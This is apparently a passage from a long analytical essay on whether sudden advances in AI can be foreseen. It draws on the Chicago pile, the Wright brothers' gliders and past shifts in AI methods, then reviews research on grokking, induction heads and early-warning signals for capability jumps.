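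This forecast depended on knowing from theory which quantity to plot. The raw count doubled about every six layers between layers 15 and 45. Someone who extended that trend without knowing any nuclear physics would have expected about 5,500 counts a minute at layer 57 and seen no reason to keep cadmium strips in the pile.

The theory needed measurements that nobody had at first. In early 1939 Fermi thought fission probably released too few neutrons for a chain reaction. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Fermi replied "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard, a physicist who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, urged him to keep the work secret. By mid-March both men's experiments suggested about two neutrons per fission, which made a reaction look barely possible. Fermi's colleagues built and tested about thirty small piles before attempting the full-sized one, but they still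 slightly underestimated their materials. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official 1945 account, reports that the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimate required. If the builders had not taken measurements every night, they could have passed the threshold before they expected to reach it.

They also needed access to the pile. Fermi remarks in *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1* that an outsider who got past the guards would have seen only "a crude pile of black bricks and wooden timbers".

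### What outsiders could see once physicists stopped publishing

For the first year or so, outsiders could follow fission research in the journals. In the spring of 1939, Szilard and his friends tried to arrange a voluntary silence. British and American physicists were willing, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was not, partly because it doubted that everyone would comply. In April the group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. Weart credits it with prompting scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. The paper thus gave warning more than three years before the Chicago pile and six years before the bomb.

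In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission. The physicists had already begun to withhold some of their most informative results. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Another withheld paper, by Louis Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb, though he didn't realise it. APS News (2024) reports that the withheld studies were not published until 1946.

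An observer could have learned little from spending at this stage. By November 1941 the US government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, according to the official history at Atomic Archive, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars. Insiders were soon confident enough to spend far more. Before the pile had worked, officials were negotiating with DuPont over a plant based on the same principles, which became the $350 million Hanford works.

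According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov was serving in the army in 1942 when he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Nuclear Museum also lists the letter, but not his reason for writing it.

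If the story is right, Flerov had about three years' warning from evidence available in any good library. But he had discovered a form of fission himself and knew which papers ought to have been there. He couldn't tell from their absence how close the Americans were. The papers might also have been missing for an innocent reason, since war work of all kinds was taking physicists away from their usual research. Treating every subject with a shrinking literature as a secret weapons programme would have produced many false alarms.

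### Gliders before aeroplanes

The Wright brothers had no earlier aeroplane that flew 80% slower, as Yudkowsky rightly says, but they did have gliders, which they tested at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, each year from 1900 to 1902. The second glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables, so they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of model wings. The third glider, designed with the new data, covered more than 600 feet in its best flights.

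None of this had any practical use, but it measured progress towards powered flight. A glider that loses one foot of height for every seven feet it travels needs a thrust of about a seventh of its weight to fly level, so the brothers could estimate how powerful an engine they needed before they had one. In December 1903 their longest powered flight covered 852 feet, not much further than their best glides. Progress afterwards was fairly smooth. Between 1903 and 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump in airspeed records equal to more than ten years of progress, and that jump was equal to 19 years.

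Like Fermi, the Wright brothers used theory to decide what to measure and had an apparatus to measure it on. But outsiders needed little technical knowledge to judge the brothers' progress, because anyone on the beach could watch a glide and pace out its length. Wilbur Wright also described the early experiments to a society of engineers in Chicago in 1901. To judge the progress of Fermi's pile, a visitor would have needed the foil counts and enough physics to interpret them.

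Progress at a laboratory working on a threshold paradigm could be harder to judge than in either case. If the laboratory's system improved itself, the gain from each cycle might correspond to *k*, but there is no established theory of general intelligence for working out what to plot or where the threshold lies. Without one, researchers with complete access to their own system could be as surprised as the physicists who thought superconductivity could not occur above 30 kelvin.

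## Did earlier AI methods give warning before they took over?

AI researchers have replaced their leading methods several times, so their field offers closer comparisons than reactors or aeroplanes. Since 2010, deep neural networks have taken over image recognition, transformers have taken over language, self-play has taken over board games, and reinforcement learning has turned language models into reasoning models. Some of these changes were too small to count as paradigm shifts. All four had public forerunners three to fifty years earlier, which most researchers discounted, often on reasonable grounds.

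### Cheques, traffic signs and AlexNet

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built the first neural network that could identify handwritten characters, according to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*. They used a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image and so can recognise a shape wherever it appears. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a commercial cheque reader, built around such networks, that read several million cheques a day.

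A year earlier, Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio had announced "a new machine learning paradigm" in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*. They meant a graph-based way of training all the parts of the cheque reader together, which is unrelated to today's transformers. The method that later took over, the convolutional network, was only one component of their system.

Success with cheques was weak evidence about photographs, which vary far more. Researchers also lacked a large enough collection of labelled pictures until ImageNet appeared in 2009. It eventually grew to more than 14 million pictures. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), an annual contest began in 2010 and used about 1.2 million pictures from the collection, in 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses about each picture, and its error rate was the share for which all five were wrong.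 The best program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%.

Meanwhile, deep networks were outperforming older methods on other tasks. In 2011, Microsoft researchers used them to cut errors in transcribing telephone conversations by about a third. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (February 2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported near-human accuracy on handwritten digits and about half the human error rate on traffic signs. They trained their networks on graphics cards, which made training fast enough to be practical.

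Few ImageNet contestants acted on these results. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* counts only one or two entries that used deep learning in 2012. One was AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, with an error rate of 16.4%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists the University of Oxford's entry that year at 27.0%. A year later, almost every entry used deep learning.

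AlexNet's jump in image recognition performance was smaller than its reputation suggests. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that it equaled three years of progress at the earlier pace when measured by the raw error rate, four by the logarithm of that rate, or six by its inverse. All three are below the ten years that AI Impacts required in its search for technological jumps, although the earlier trend is based on only two contests, which is little data.

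People who first paid attention in 2012 still had some time. The winning ImageNet error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, below the 5.1% that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives for a skilled human. Refinement continued after that, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. AlexNet was therefore far from the limit of its method, which counts somewhat against Byrnes's view that researchers approach a method's limit quickly.

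### Designs whose advantage grows with scale

The transformer replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads a passage one word at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can use every earlier word directly. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and within three years it was the usual choice for all kinds of language tasks. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* counts ChatGPT, in 2022, as its first commercial success, but Google had been using a transformer in its search engine since 2019.

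Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared the two designs. (This is the same Kaplan who is now at Anthropic.) The LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. The loss of a transformer also followed a simple law as its number of weights, *N*, increased:

loss = (*C*/*N*)^0.076

*C* is a constant, so each doubling of *N* cuts the loss by about 5%.

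Laws of this kind explain how a design can look inferior and still win. Suppose an established design has a loss of *a*/*N*^*α* and a newcomer has a loss of *b*/*N*^*β*. If both *b* and *β* are larger than their counterparts, the newcomer is worse when small and better when large. The two draw level when

*N* = (*b*/*a*)^(1/(*β* − *α*))

With exponents of 0.066 and 0.076, a new method whose constant is 20% larger catches up at about 80 million weights. If its constant is 25% larger, it catches up at about 5 billion. Researchers who have measured both slopes can therefore be fairly sure that the new method will catch up but very unsure when.

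The transformer was already ahead of the LSTM in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million weights and found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017 training runs. Estimates of the advantage vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts it at about sevenfold, or nearly two years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

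*Foom & Doom 1* correctly cites the LSTM and transformer curves as a precedent for a new algorithm having its own relationship between compute and performance. But the transformer's advantage was smallest at small scale, whereas Byrnes expects the next paradigm to excel with very little compute.

In image recognition, transformers started out behind convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into small squares and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. A convolutional network has some knowledge of pictures built in, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together, while a transformer has to learn most of this from examples. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, had trained a strong convolutional network on the same three collections of pictures, so the two can be compared.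 The scores are the percentage of ImageNet pictures that each network identified with a single guess.

| Pictures used in training | Vision transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| 14 million | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| 303 million | 87.8 | 87.5 |

The transformer's score in the top row doesn't include refinements that added 0.15 and 0.64 points to the two scores below it, but those gains are far too small to close the gap. A larger transformer trained on the largest collection scored 88.55. The group also trained networks on random samples of that collection. With 9 million pictures, a small transformer did much worse than a comparable convolutional network, but with 90 million it did better.

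A laboratory with only the smallest dataset would have had good reason to reject the transformer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues call that result "seemingly discouraging". Outsiders could not have run the decisive test because the largest dataset belonged to Google, but the other two were public. From the smaller public dataset to the larger, the transformer gained almost nine points and the convolutional network about four, so an outsider who compared the gains would have had reason to expect the transformer to overtake the convolutional network.

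Networks that combined the two designs did slightly better than pure transformers when compute was scarce, but the difference vanished in larger models. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that developers would get useful results early by combining a new method with an old one.

### Self-play

AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, began learning Go in 2017 by playing random moves. It reached the level of a human amateur after three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data*. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that after 36 hours it could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An alert set at amateur level would have given an overseer 33 hours' notice before AlphaGo Zero could beat that version.

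*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) appeared less than two months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. It reported that AlphaZero had learned chess in much the same way. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and then lost none of 100 games against it. In shogi (Japanese chess), it overtook the champion program in under two hours.

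These times depend heavily on hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so four hours of training took 20,000 chip-hours. Ten of the same chips would have needed nearly three months, and anyone tracking the program's rating could have watched it rise. Silver and Hassabis (2017) say in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round of training improved play by only a small amount.

Outsiders had far more notice that something like this was possible. Silver, Hubert and colleagues cite research on programs that learn board games going back to 1967, when Arthur Samuel was working on draughts. Silver and Hassabis give approximate Elo ratings for successive Go programs: about 1,900 for Crazy Stone; 3,100, 3,700 and 4,800 for three versions of AlphaGo; and just over 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero.

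The largest leap in Go by this measure came with the first AlphaGo, which learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero was at most a few hundred points stronger than the best previous version. It went from nothing to mastery in days of training, but it was a modest step relative to the research effort. The method's success in other games was more surprising. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong.

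Self-play comes closest of these methods to a threshold paradigm, because it had no significant commercial use before it dominated board games. But unlike most useful work, board games have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate and score as many practice games as needed.

### Reasoning models

In 2022 researchers were already training language models on the models' own written-out solutions, using only those that led to correct answers. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explained to outsiders in detail how to train such a model.

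DeepSeek's method has the model write 16 answers to each problem and gives each answer a reward, *r*, according to whether it is correct. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (*r* − average of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If every answer is wrong, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem. (A separate reward for correct layout doesn't change this.) A model that solves a problem with probability *p* has this chance of at least one success:

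1 − (1 − *p*)^16

The chance is 93% if *p* is 15%, 15% if *p* is 1%, and under 2% if *p* is 0.1%. A sound method can therefore look useless when the base model is weak.

DeepSeek's early experiments fit this explanation. The company began with base models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils. Their answers got longer but became repetitive. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights improved substantially. The largest went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME during training. Its score jumped at step 8,200, but that was when the developers doubled the permitted length of its answers.

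Size was not the whole explanation, however. DeepSeek later applied reinforcement learning to a different 7-billion-weight model, one specialised in mathematics, and it scored 22.3%, while a conventionally trained version scored 7.9%. DeepSeek chose a model released before o1 to ensure that its training material contained no examples of such reasoning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a model of the same size from Xiaomi that reached 56.4%, well above the 47.0% that DeepSeek had got from a model with 32 billion weights. The threshold evidently depended on the quality of the base model and the details of training as well as on size. (Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow is a wider question.)

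Small models could also learn the skill by copying. DeepSeek trained a model with only 1.5 billion weights on examples produced with R1's help, and it scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Discovering the method had required a large model, but once one laboratory had succeeded, others could give small models much of the benefit with little compute.

There were also false alarms in the months after R1. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested small reasoning models whose developers had reported gains from further reinforcement learning. One team had claimed improvements of 10 to 15% on mathematics tests, but the retest found no statistically significant gain. Only one of the retested models showed robust improvement across the tests.

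### How much notice was there?

The lead times in the table run from the first public sign to dominance. The dates of dominance are approximate.

| Change | First public sign | First commercial use | Dominance | Lead time | Who acted early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for images | 1989 | By 1997 | 2013 | 24 years | Bell Labs, then Schmidhuber's group |
| Transformers for language | 2017 | 2019 | About 2020 | 3 years | Google and OpenAI |
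| Self-play for board games | 1967 | None beforehand | 2017 | 50 years | DeepMind |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 3 years | OpenAI, then DeepSeek |

Earlier AI methods did give warning signs, and most people discounted them. But counting from the first sign overstates how much warning there was, since nobody could have inferred AlphaZero from a draughts program. More persuasive evidence came much later. The traffic-sign result preceded AlexNet by only months, and AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol preceded AlphaGo Zero by about a year and a half.

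Commercial use did not reliably indicate when a method would become dominant. Neural networks read cheques for about fifteen years before they dominated image recognition, while reasoning models went from first sale to dominance in about a year. The cheque reader is also a good example of the niche application that Byrnes allows for in a threshold paradigm. It showed that the method worked, but not when it would work on much else.

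The table makes early warnings look more reliable than they were, because it includes only methods that succeeded. It can show how often a jump had a forerunner, but not how often a promising forerunner was never followed by a jump, which is needed to estimate the false-alarm rate. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the first trainable neural network, was talking about handwriting recognition in interviews in 1958, according to Guinness World Records. Anyone who prepared for it then would have waited 31 years for LeCun's network.

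Some obvious extrapolations have also failed. DeepSeek tried to improve language models' reasoning with a search similar to AlphaGo's search through possible moves, but could not make it work at scale. It also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and concluded that the benefits did not justify the extra computation. Credible research supported both ideas, and DeepSeek warns that its failures do not prove they can't work.

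Comparing how fast two designs improve with scale may produce fewer false alarms than looking for promising results. When Gundlach and colleagues undid a set of later improvements to the transformer, the simplified version needed more compute but improved with scale at almost the same rate, while the LSTM improved more slowly. The test identified the move from the LSTM to the transformer as the change that mattered most, using models small enough for a university to train. But it requires two designs that can already do the same task, so it can't compare a language model with a simulation of the cortex that cannot yet predict text.

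## What happens inside a network before a sudden jump, and can the jump be forecast?

While a system still fails completely, its developers have no curve of improvement to compare with a rival's, but they can inspect all its weights, which may be changing in an orderly way even though test scores stay flat. Such changes are easiest to look for in small networks that improve abruptly within a single training run, because researchers can repeat the run with little compute and examine how the finished network works.

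### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights to divide in arithmetic modulo 97. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. One divided by two is 49, for example, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 97 plus 1. The network trained on a random half of the 9,312 entries in the division table. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network started with no information about their order, such as that 5 comes after 4.

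The network had memorised almost all of its training entries after fewer than 1,000 training steps. On the other half of the table, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and needed nearly a million steps to get almost all of the entries right. Power and colleagues were the first to report this delayed improvement, called grokking.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the set-up. Power and colleagues left weight decay out of this run to show how late the jump could come. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favours solutions that need only small weights. In a related puzzle about rearranging five objects, adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed. When the training set held 25 to 30% of that puzzle's table, cutting it by 1% made the network take 40 to 50% longer. With plenty of examples, the delay mostly disappeared.

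Some networks did not make the jump within the steps allowed. A network trained on 95% of the table for the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* memorised those examples but did not generalise to the remaining 5%. Before the jump, accuracy does not distinguish a network that will grok from one that never will, because both are nearly perfect on the training examples and close to chance on the rest.

### How a network learns to add

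Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network learns during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It does this for five values of *k*, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then combines the angles of the two numbers using a formula from school trigonometry:

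cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar formula gives the sine. For every possible answer *c*, the network then computes

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

and adds up the results for the five frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

A single frequency would produce near ties. At *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five frequencies counted equally, that wrong answer would total only 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network depends on these five frequencies by deleting parts of its output. Deleting any one of the five greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70%.

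Training went through three stages.

| Steps | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method forms alongside the memorised answers | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers | Jumps to nearly 100% |

The visible jump therefore came after the network had built the method. Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden stage with two progress measures, quantities computed inside a network that move steadily while its visible performance is still flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five important waves are kept in the network's output. It began to fall well before accuracy on unseen sums rose. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five waves are removed. It is low at first, because a network that has only memorised hardly uses those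 waves, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the rotation method.

These measures help explain the jump, but they would not have forecast it. Computing them required knowing which frequencies the finished network would use, and networks with the same settings can settle on different ones. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Fermi's group knew its reactor would become self-sustaining when the plotted line reached zero, but nobody knew of a value of restricted loss at which the jump would come.

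A simpler quantity, the sum of the squared weights, also fell smoothly during the hidden stage. Researchers can measure it without hindsight, so it looks like a more practical warning signal, but later experiments showed that it can easily fail.

### When being nearly right earns nothing

The rotation method is at least partly useful before it is complete, but *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a task with no partial credit. The network receives a string of random bits, say 50, and has to predict whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The training data doesn't identify the three bits, and there are 19,600 possibilities. A network that uses only two of the three still gets only half its answers right, because the third bit reverses the correct answer half the time.

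Many kinds of network learned the task, and most stayed at chance for a long period before their errors fell rapidly. In a million trials, no run finished almost immediately. This is evidence against the idea that training tries combinations at random until it hits the right one, because a few lucky runs should then have finished that quickly. The time to success also depended mainly on the random starting weights, and much less on which examples the network saw.

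Barak and colleagues showed that training instead strengthens the relevant weights little by little. At the start, the average adjustment to a relevant weight differs slightly from that to an irrelevant one, and many steps in the same direction add up. The researchers tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew steadily while the error rate was flat, and it looked different when they trained a network on pure noise. The comparison with noise matters because a progress measure that also rises when there is nothing to learn would produce false alarms.

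For a simplified network, they proved how little of this progress is visible. They divided the input into *k* groups of *m* bits, with one relevant bit in each group. If *k* is at least 3, the share of training time during which the network makes errors on 49% or more of examples is at least

1 − *C* × *m*^(1 − *k*/2)

where *C* is a constant. With six relevant bits, making the groups ten times larger shrinks the subtracted part a hundredfold. On hard versions of the task, almost all of the learning happens while the network seems no better than a coin.

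The flat period isn't inevitable, however. In two of the network designs that Barak and colleagues tested, the error rate fell steadily from the start, so whether a task gives visible warning can depend on the kind of network learning it.

### Induction heads

Language models also go through a sudden change early in training, involving attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look back at earlier tokens and copy information from them. One kind, the induction head, completes patterns that have already appeared in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model comes to "Mrs" again, the induction head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

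This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer labels each token with the one before it, so "Dursley" carries the label "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head attends to the token labeled "Mrs" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including nonsense the model has never seen.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its input without changing its weights, by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability given to the correct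 token is about 49% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. In large models, the whole change happened in the first 1 or 2% of training.

Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was big enough to produce a small bump in the overall loss curve, which Olsson and colleagues describe as unusual. Many abilities of interest, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens for their arrival to be visible on that curve.

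To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, the researchers looked at one-layer models, which can't form the two-step circuit and never learned much from context. They then added one adjustable number per head, which let each head combine information about a token with information about the one before it. With this change, one-layer models went through the jump, and deeper models went through it earlier. Removing induction heads from small trained models also took away much of their in-context learning. In large models the evidence is only a correlation, and other circuits that form at the same time may contribute.

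The two heads depend on each other, which probably explains why the change is abrupt. Nanda and colleagues point out that in a text of random tokens with one repeated passage, a previous-token head is useless until another head uses its labels. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit into three parts and attributes the sudden change to their interaction.

A simple model shows how steady growth inside a network can produce a sudden jump. Suppose a circuit has two parts with equal strengths *u* and *v*, and its benefit is *u* × *v*. A small improvement in one part helps in proportion to the other's strength, so each part grows at a rate proportional to the other's strength. Because the strengths are equal, both grow exponentially. If each grows from 1% of full strength to 100% over training, then halfway through each has reached 10% and the circuit delivers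 1% of its full benefit. Three-quarters of the way through, it delivers 10%, and the other 90% arrives in the last quarter. A plot of the logarithm of either part's strength would be a straight line throughout, but making that plot requires knowing what the parts are.

Knowing the mechanism can also show what the timing depends on. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a minimal version of the task and finds that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long.

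### Warnings from the loss landscape

Other researchers have looked for a warning signal that requires no knowledge of what the network is learning. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used the fact that two training steps can give different results depending on their order. Xu took two random batches of training examples, A and B, and from the same starting weights applied A's adjustment and then B's, then started again and applied B's before A's. The signal is

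distance between the two results / (length of step A × length of step B)

If the loss changes at a constant rate in every direction, order makes no difference and the signal is zero. The signal grows as the slope varies more from place to place. Xu counted a warning when the signal exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value.

Xu tested the signal on two tasks. In SCAN, a transformer with 1.5 million weights translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other, Dyck, a network with 150,000 weights reads a string of brackets and reports how many are open at each point. Twelve of the 13 SCAN runs grokked, and 11 of these gave a warning first, by between 800 and 112,000 steps. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked. Xu lists leads of 200 to 65,000 steps for all 15, although the law fitted to the results uses only 14. For SCAN, the fitted law is

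lead time = 0.149 × *t*^1.18

where *t* is the step at which the network groks. Because the exponent is greater than 1, Xu concludes that slower training gives proportionally more warning.

The law is less useful for forecasting than it looks because it requires *t*, which is what a forecaster is trying to find. For *t* above about 39,000 steps, it also gives a lead longer than *t* itself, which would put the warning before the start of training. The pattern may arise simply because the warning step varied much less than the grokking step. In the SCAN runs, the warning always came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. The lead is the grokking step minus the warning step, so subtracting a small, fairly stable number from a widely varying one makes the lead grow slightly faster than in proportion to *t*. The warning also gave little indication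 of when grokking would come. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, it came at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

The signal may also be a poor guide to whether the jump will come at all. Xu trained six networks without weight decay, none of which grokked, and reports this as an absence of false positives. That is correct only if the signal did not rise in those six runs. Xu's earlier study of modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), included two operations that the network never learned to generalise. The signal still rose 30- to 50-fold on them, well past the tenfold mark, and Xu calls its rise necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

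Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested a warning method for grokking and counted its false alarms in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples, fitted a simple model to the recent changes, and raised an alarm when the fit became unusually bad. They tested the method on 17 new runs of modular addition, five of which grokked.

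| Alarm setting | Grokking runs caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 12 | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5 | 11 | 1,774 steps |
| Intermediate | 4 | 6 | 1,068 steps |
| Strict | 2 | 3 | Not given |

At the intermediate setting, only four of the ten alarms were right. In the earlier example of a hundred research programmes of which one will jump, an alarm this accurate would raise the estimated chance that a programme will jump from 1% to 1.6%. With a different set of random seeds, the same rule caught none of the grokking runs.

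Other work reports better separation between runs that grok and runs that do not. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), a measure of the training process distinguishes them 100 to 200 passes through the data before the jump. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) gives a formula for when grokking will occur, but each new task requires a short pilot run to calibrate it.

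### Forecasts tested on runs where the ability cannot form

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) applied stricter tests to a different kind of signal. Howe forecast a single ability, copying repeated passages with an induction head, and used the previous-token head as the warning signal because the induction circuit is known to require it.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language in which passages often repeat. A model counted as having the ability to predict repeated sequences when its advantage on them reached 2 on the loss scale, meaning it gave the right token about seven times the probability. The models reached this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The early-warning alarm went off when an attention head in the first layer reached a fixed score for attending to the previous token.

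The alarms based on the previous-token head went off in almost exactly the order in which the ability appeared across runs, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). Their median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time the ability took to form. Howe also tried an alarm based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight to give it the best chance. It had the same rank correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the ability had appeared.

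Howe used 15 of the runs to forecast that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It did in all 15 remaining runs. That 300-step range is much narrower than the 1,750-step range that a forecast based on past results alone would have needed to cover all 30 runs.

Howe then published the rule before training any models on two new set-ups. All 10 forecasts were correct for the set-up with a wider network and less repetition, and 9 out of 10 were correct for the one with a new artificial language.

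To measure false alarms, Howe set up runs in which the ability could not form, either by removing all repetition from the text or by giving the network only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Without repetition, the previous-token head had no use and never developed.

That suggested a way to make the rule fail. Howe designed a "trap" language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. This made previous-token heads useful on their own, so they formed whether or not induction heads could follow. Howe trained ten networks on this language with the ability blocked, and all ten set off a false alarm.

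A repaired alarm goes off only when the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying appear together. It gave no false alarms in the same ten runs. In ten unblocked runs in the trap language, the alarms came in the same order as the jumps, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The right version of the rule gave no false alarms in any of the study's 33 blocked runs, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

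The fixed lead of about 975 steps did not last either. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the gap between alarm and ability became 2.27 times as long. Halving the number of examples in each step stretched it by a similar factor. Howe then looked at 80 runs from all the experiments and found that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the ability's appearance, with a range of 74 to 90%. Put the other way round,

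step at which the ability appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 for the multiplier and tested it on five runs at a new learning rate. All five fell within the range. Nobody knows why the fraction is about 84%, and it could be different for another ability.

The order of events also holds in language models that other groups trained. In the publicly released OLMo-2 model, Howe found the previous-token head after 1 billion tokens, when the model had no copying ability, which had appeared by the next point examined, at 21 billion tokens. But researchers can't use such models to check whether individual forecasts are accurate, because developers usually release only one run of each configuration and save it at widely spaced intervals.

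### What transfers to a new set-up

Howe's successful forecasts relied on knowing how the ability works. The previous-token head is part of the induction circuit, so it remains a relevant sign when the language or the size of the network changes. The rule still had to be revised twice, first because knowing one component wasn't enough in a language that gave it another use, and again because a lead measured in steps no longer held when the speed of training changed.

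Signals that only tended to accompany a jump did worse. The same study analysed 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On the digits, a monitor that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before the jump. Howe then tested it on runs with a changed training recipe, some of which held the overall size of the weights fixed, and the median warning fell to zero. It also fell to zero for a simpler monitor based only on the size of the weights, which had declined smoothly in Nanda's addition network.

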